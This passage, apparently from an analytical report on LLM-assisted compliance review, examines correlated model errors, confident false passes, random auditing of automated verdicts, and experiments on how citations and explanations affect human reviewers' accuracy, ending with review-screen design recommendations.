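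The reported 81% saving in manual work leaves out cases that an auditor would still have to decide. It compares the 79 cases that people examined with the 424 that GPT-5 left unsettled, but the study dropped the other 345 from the analysis. GPT-5's reliability is also unclear. Its verdict matched the human one in 87% of the 79 cases, but its accuracy was only 48% on 295 manually labelled checks, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

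The procedure accepted 1,862 verdicts because at least three models agreed, which brought its coverage at that stage to 65%. The researchers didn't draw a separate sample of these verdicts for experts to check, so the error rate is unknown.

### Why agreement can mislead

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula for the effective number of cases in a test set, the three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges.

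For two models that are each wrong in 8% of cases, the same correlation gives

> chance that both are wrong = 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.64% of the time. But when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, they then give the same wrong answer, so disagreement between them would flag only about two errors in five.

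Using models from different companies doesn't solve this. Pairs of leading models from different providers had about the same correlation as pairs of Gemini models (0.42 and 0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in a much larger group of models, where the more accurate ones shared more of their errors. The overlap varies with the task, however, and was much smaller in Peng and colleagues' test on single written criteria, which is closer to compliance work.

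Disagreement between models is more useful for choosing which verdicts to review than majority voting is for deciding them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, less than the best single model (90.5%). But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer in at most 1.6%. Sending every disagreement to a person would flag the questions where a vote overrules the only correct model, but it would also require many more reviews.

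### Confident errors

If a model accepts B as an outside test and reports 99% confidence, no threshold below 99% will send the false pass to a person. Such confident errors are common. The DeepMind results imply that the model made about 236 errors and that people saw about 111 of them. The other 125 or so, more than half, were above the threshold.

The organisation can find such errors only by sampling the cases that the system has decided. If a share f of the automatic passes is false and reviewers examine n of them at random, then

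> chance of drawing at least one false pass = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of passes are false, a sample of 20 passes has a 64% chance of including at least one false pass, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The sample has to include the most confident passes.

Reviewing a sample of passes can reveal a pattern of errors, though it doesn't correct the passes outside the sample. For example, if two sampled verdicts accept tests by the project's own team as outside tests, the organisation can change the prompt and rerun every verdict about outside tests.

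### Do citations make people more careful?

All of this assumes that reviewers notice errors, which citations are supposed to help them do. Several experiments show that citations also make people trust an answer more, whether or not that trust is warranted.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions and rate their trust in the answers. Each answer had no citations, one or five, and some citations were random links from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links raised trust further. Five citations had no more effect than one. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (about 10%), where checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025),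 an experiment with a representative US sample, also found that citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured people's accuracy directly, as distinct from their trust in the AI. In the study, 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions, and for each they saw an answer from an AI that was right half the time. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real sources, and some with both. The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct.

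| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources alone helped people resist wrong answers, raising accuracy by ten percentage points. Adding an explanation removed nearly all of that gain. The last row, which combines sources and an explanation, corresponds to a compliance rationale with citations. People opened a source in only 22–28% of cases. The questions were general knowledge, chosen because most people get them wrong, so trained auditors would probably do better.

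Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested nine ways of helping people with sentences their model was unsure about. About 70 people took part in each version. Showing search results and selected quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong (61.5% to 64.0%). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the model was right but significantly lowered it when the model was wrong.

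With quotations to help them, the majority vote of several raters raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, quotations made no significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. An organisation therefore needs to retest its review screen as its staff gain experience.

### A test with legal requirements

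*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a compliance review. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the company that claims the money, but only if the company's documents meet certain requirements. The team built an assistant that retrieves pages from the case file, has GPT-4.1 extract quotations, and confirms that the quotations exist in the file. It gives a verdict and a cited explanation for each requirement. Sixty-six law students each reviewed 12 cases, with or without the assistant.

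Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and needed 25.9% less time. Their confidence didn't rise significantly. The published rates imply these counts of defects, meaning requirements that the documents failed to meet:

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without assistant | Caught with assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of last payment | 32 | 29 | 31 |
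| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

False passes fell from 22 to 14, but six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement. Each of the others differed by at most two cases. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false fails, which fell from about 128 to about 70 on these five requirements. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that assistance with citations saves time and prevents needless rejections, and weaker evidence that it helps people catch missing proof.

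The rules may also have slightly favoured the assisted group, because after ten minutes the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which would have hurt slower reviewers more. Assisted students sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's errors.

Experts miss many errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest, and they rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's.

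Using a model as the reviewer can cause the opposite problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Detailed accounts of how the work was done made some overseers reject correct work, but didn't make the overseers miss errors.

### What the 60% saving leaves out

Roman and colleagues report about 60% less review effort than with the accounting firm's existing process, but only in their conclusion. They don't say how they measured the reduction or how many errors reviewers let through. The reduction could come from skipping some verdicts or from checking each one faster, which carry different risks.

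In their test set, the system passed 94 of 183 controls, 11 of them wrongly. If reviewers skipped every pass, they would avoid about half the reviews but miss all 11 errors. If they checked every pass quickly and caught 44% of the errors, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, about six false passes would remain. To find out how many actually remain, the firm could have a second team judge a random sample of finished cases without seeing the earlier verdicts.

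### Designing the review

The experiments favour showing reviewers the passages before the verdict. In the example, the screen would list the three elements of the requirement with the passages found for each, including their titles and dates. The reviewer would record a verdict and only then see the system's verdict and rationale. If the two verdicts differ, a second person would decide. The screen also needs a search box and links to the full documents, because the decisive passage may not be among those shown. A reviewer who reads C before seeing the system's verdict of "met" has more reason to open Annex 4.

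Reviewers should also see contrary passages beside the supporting ones. The system can find these with a second search for signs of failure, such as "outside test overdue, postponed or unpublished", which shares the word "unpublished" with D. It should show the passages without a written argument for each side. When Jain, Bridgers and colleagues showed people two opposing AI arguments, people were no more accurate than with no help and significantly less accurate than with quotations alone. None of these studies tested opposing passages without arguments, so an organisation should first try the design on cases with known answers.

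Some review time has to go to random audits of passes. An organisation with time for 100 reviews a month might use 70 for flagged cases and 30 for passes that the system would otherwise have decided alone. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell the two groups apart, or they may treat the audited passes as safe. Adding a few old cases with known false passes would show how many errors the reviewers catch, a figure missing from the report of the 60% saving.
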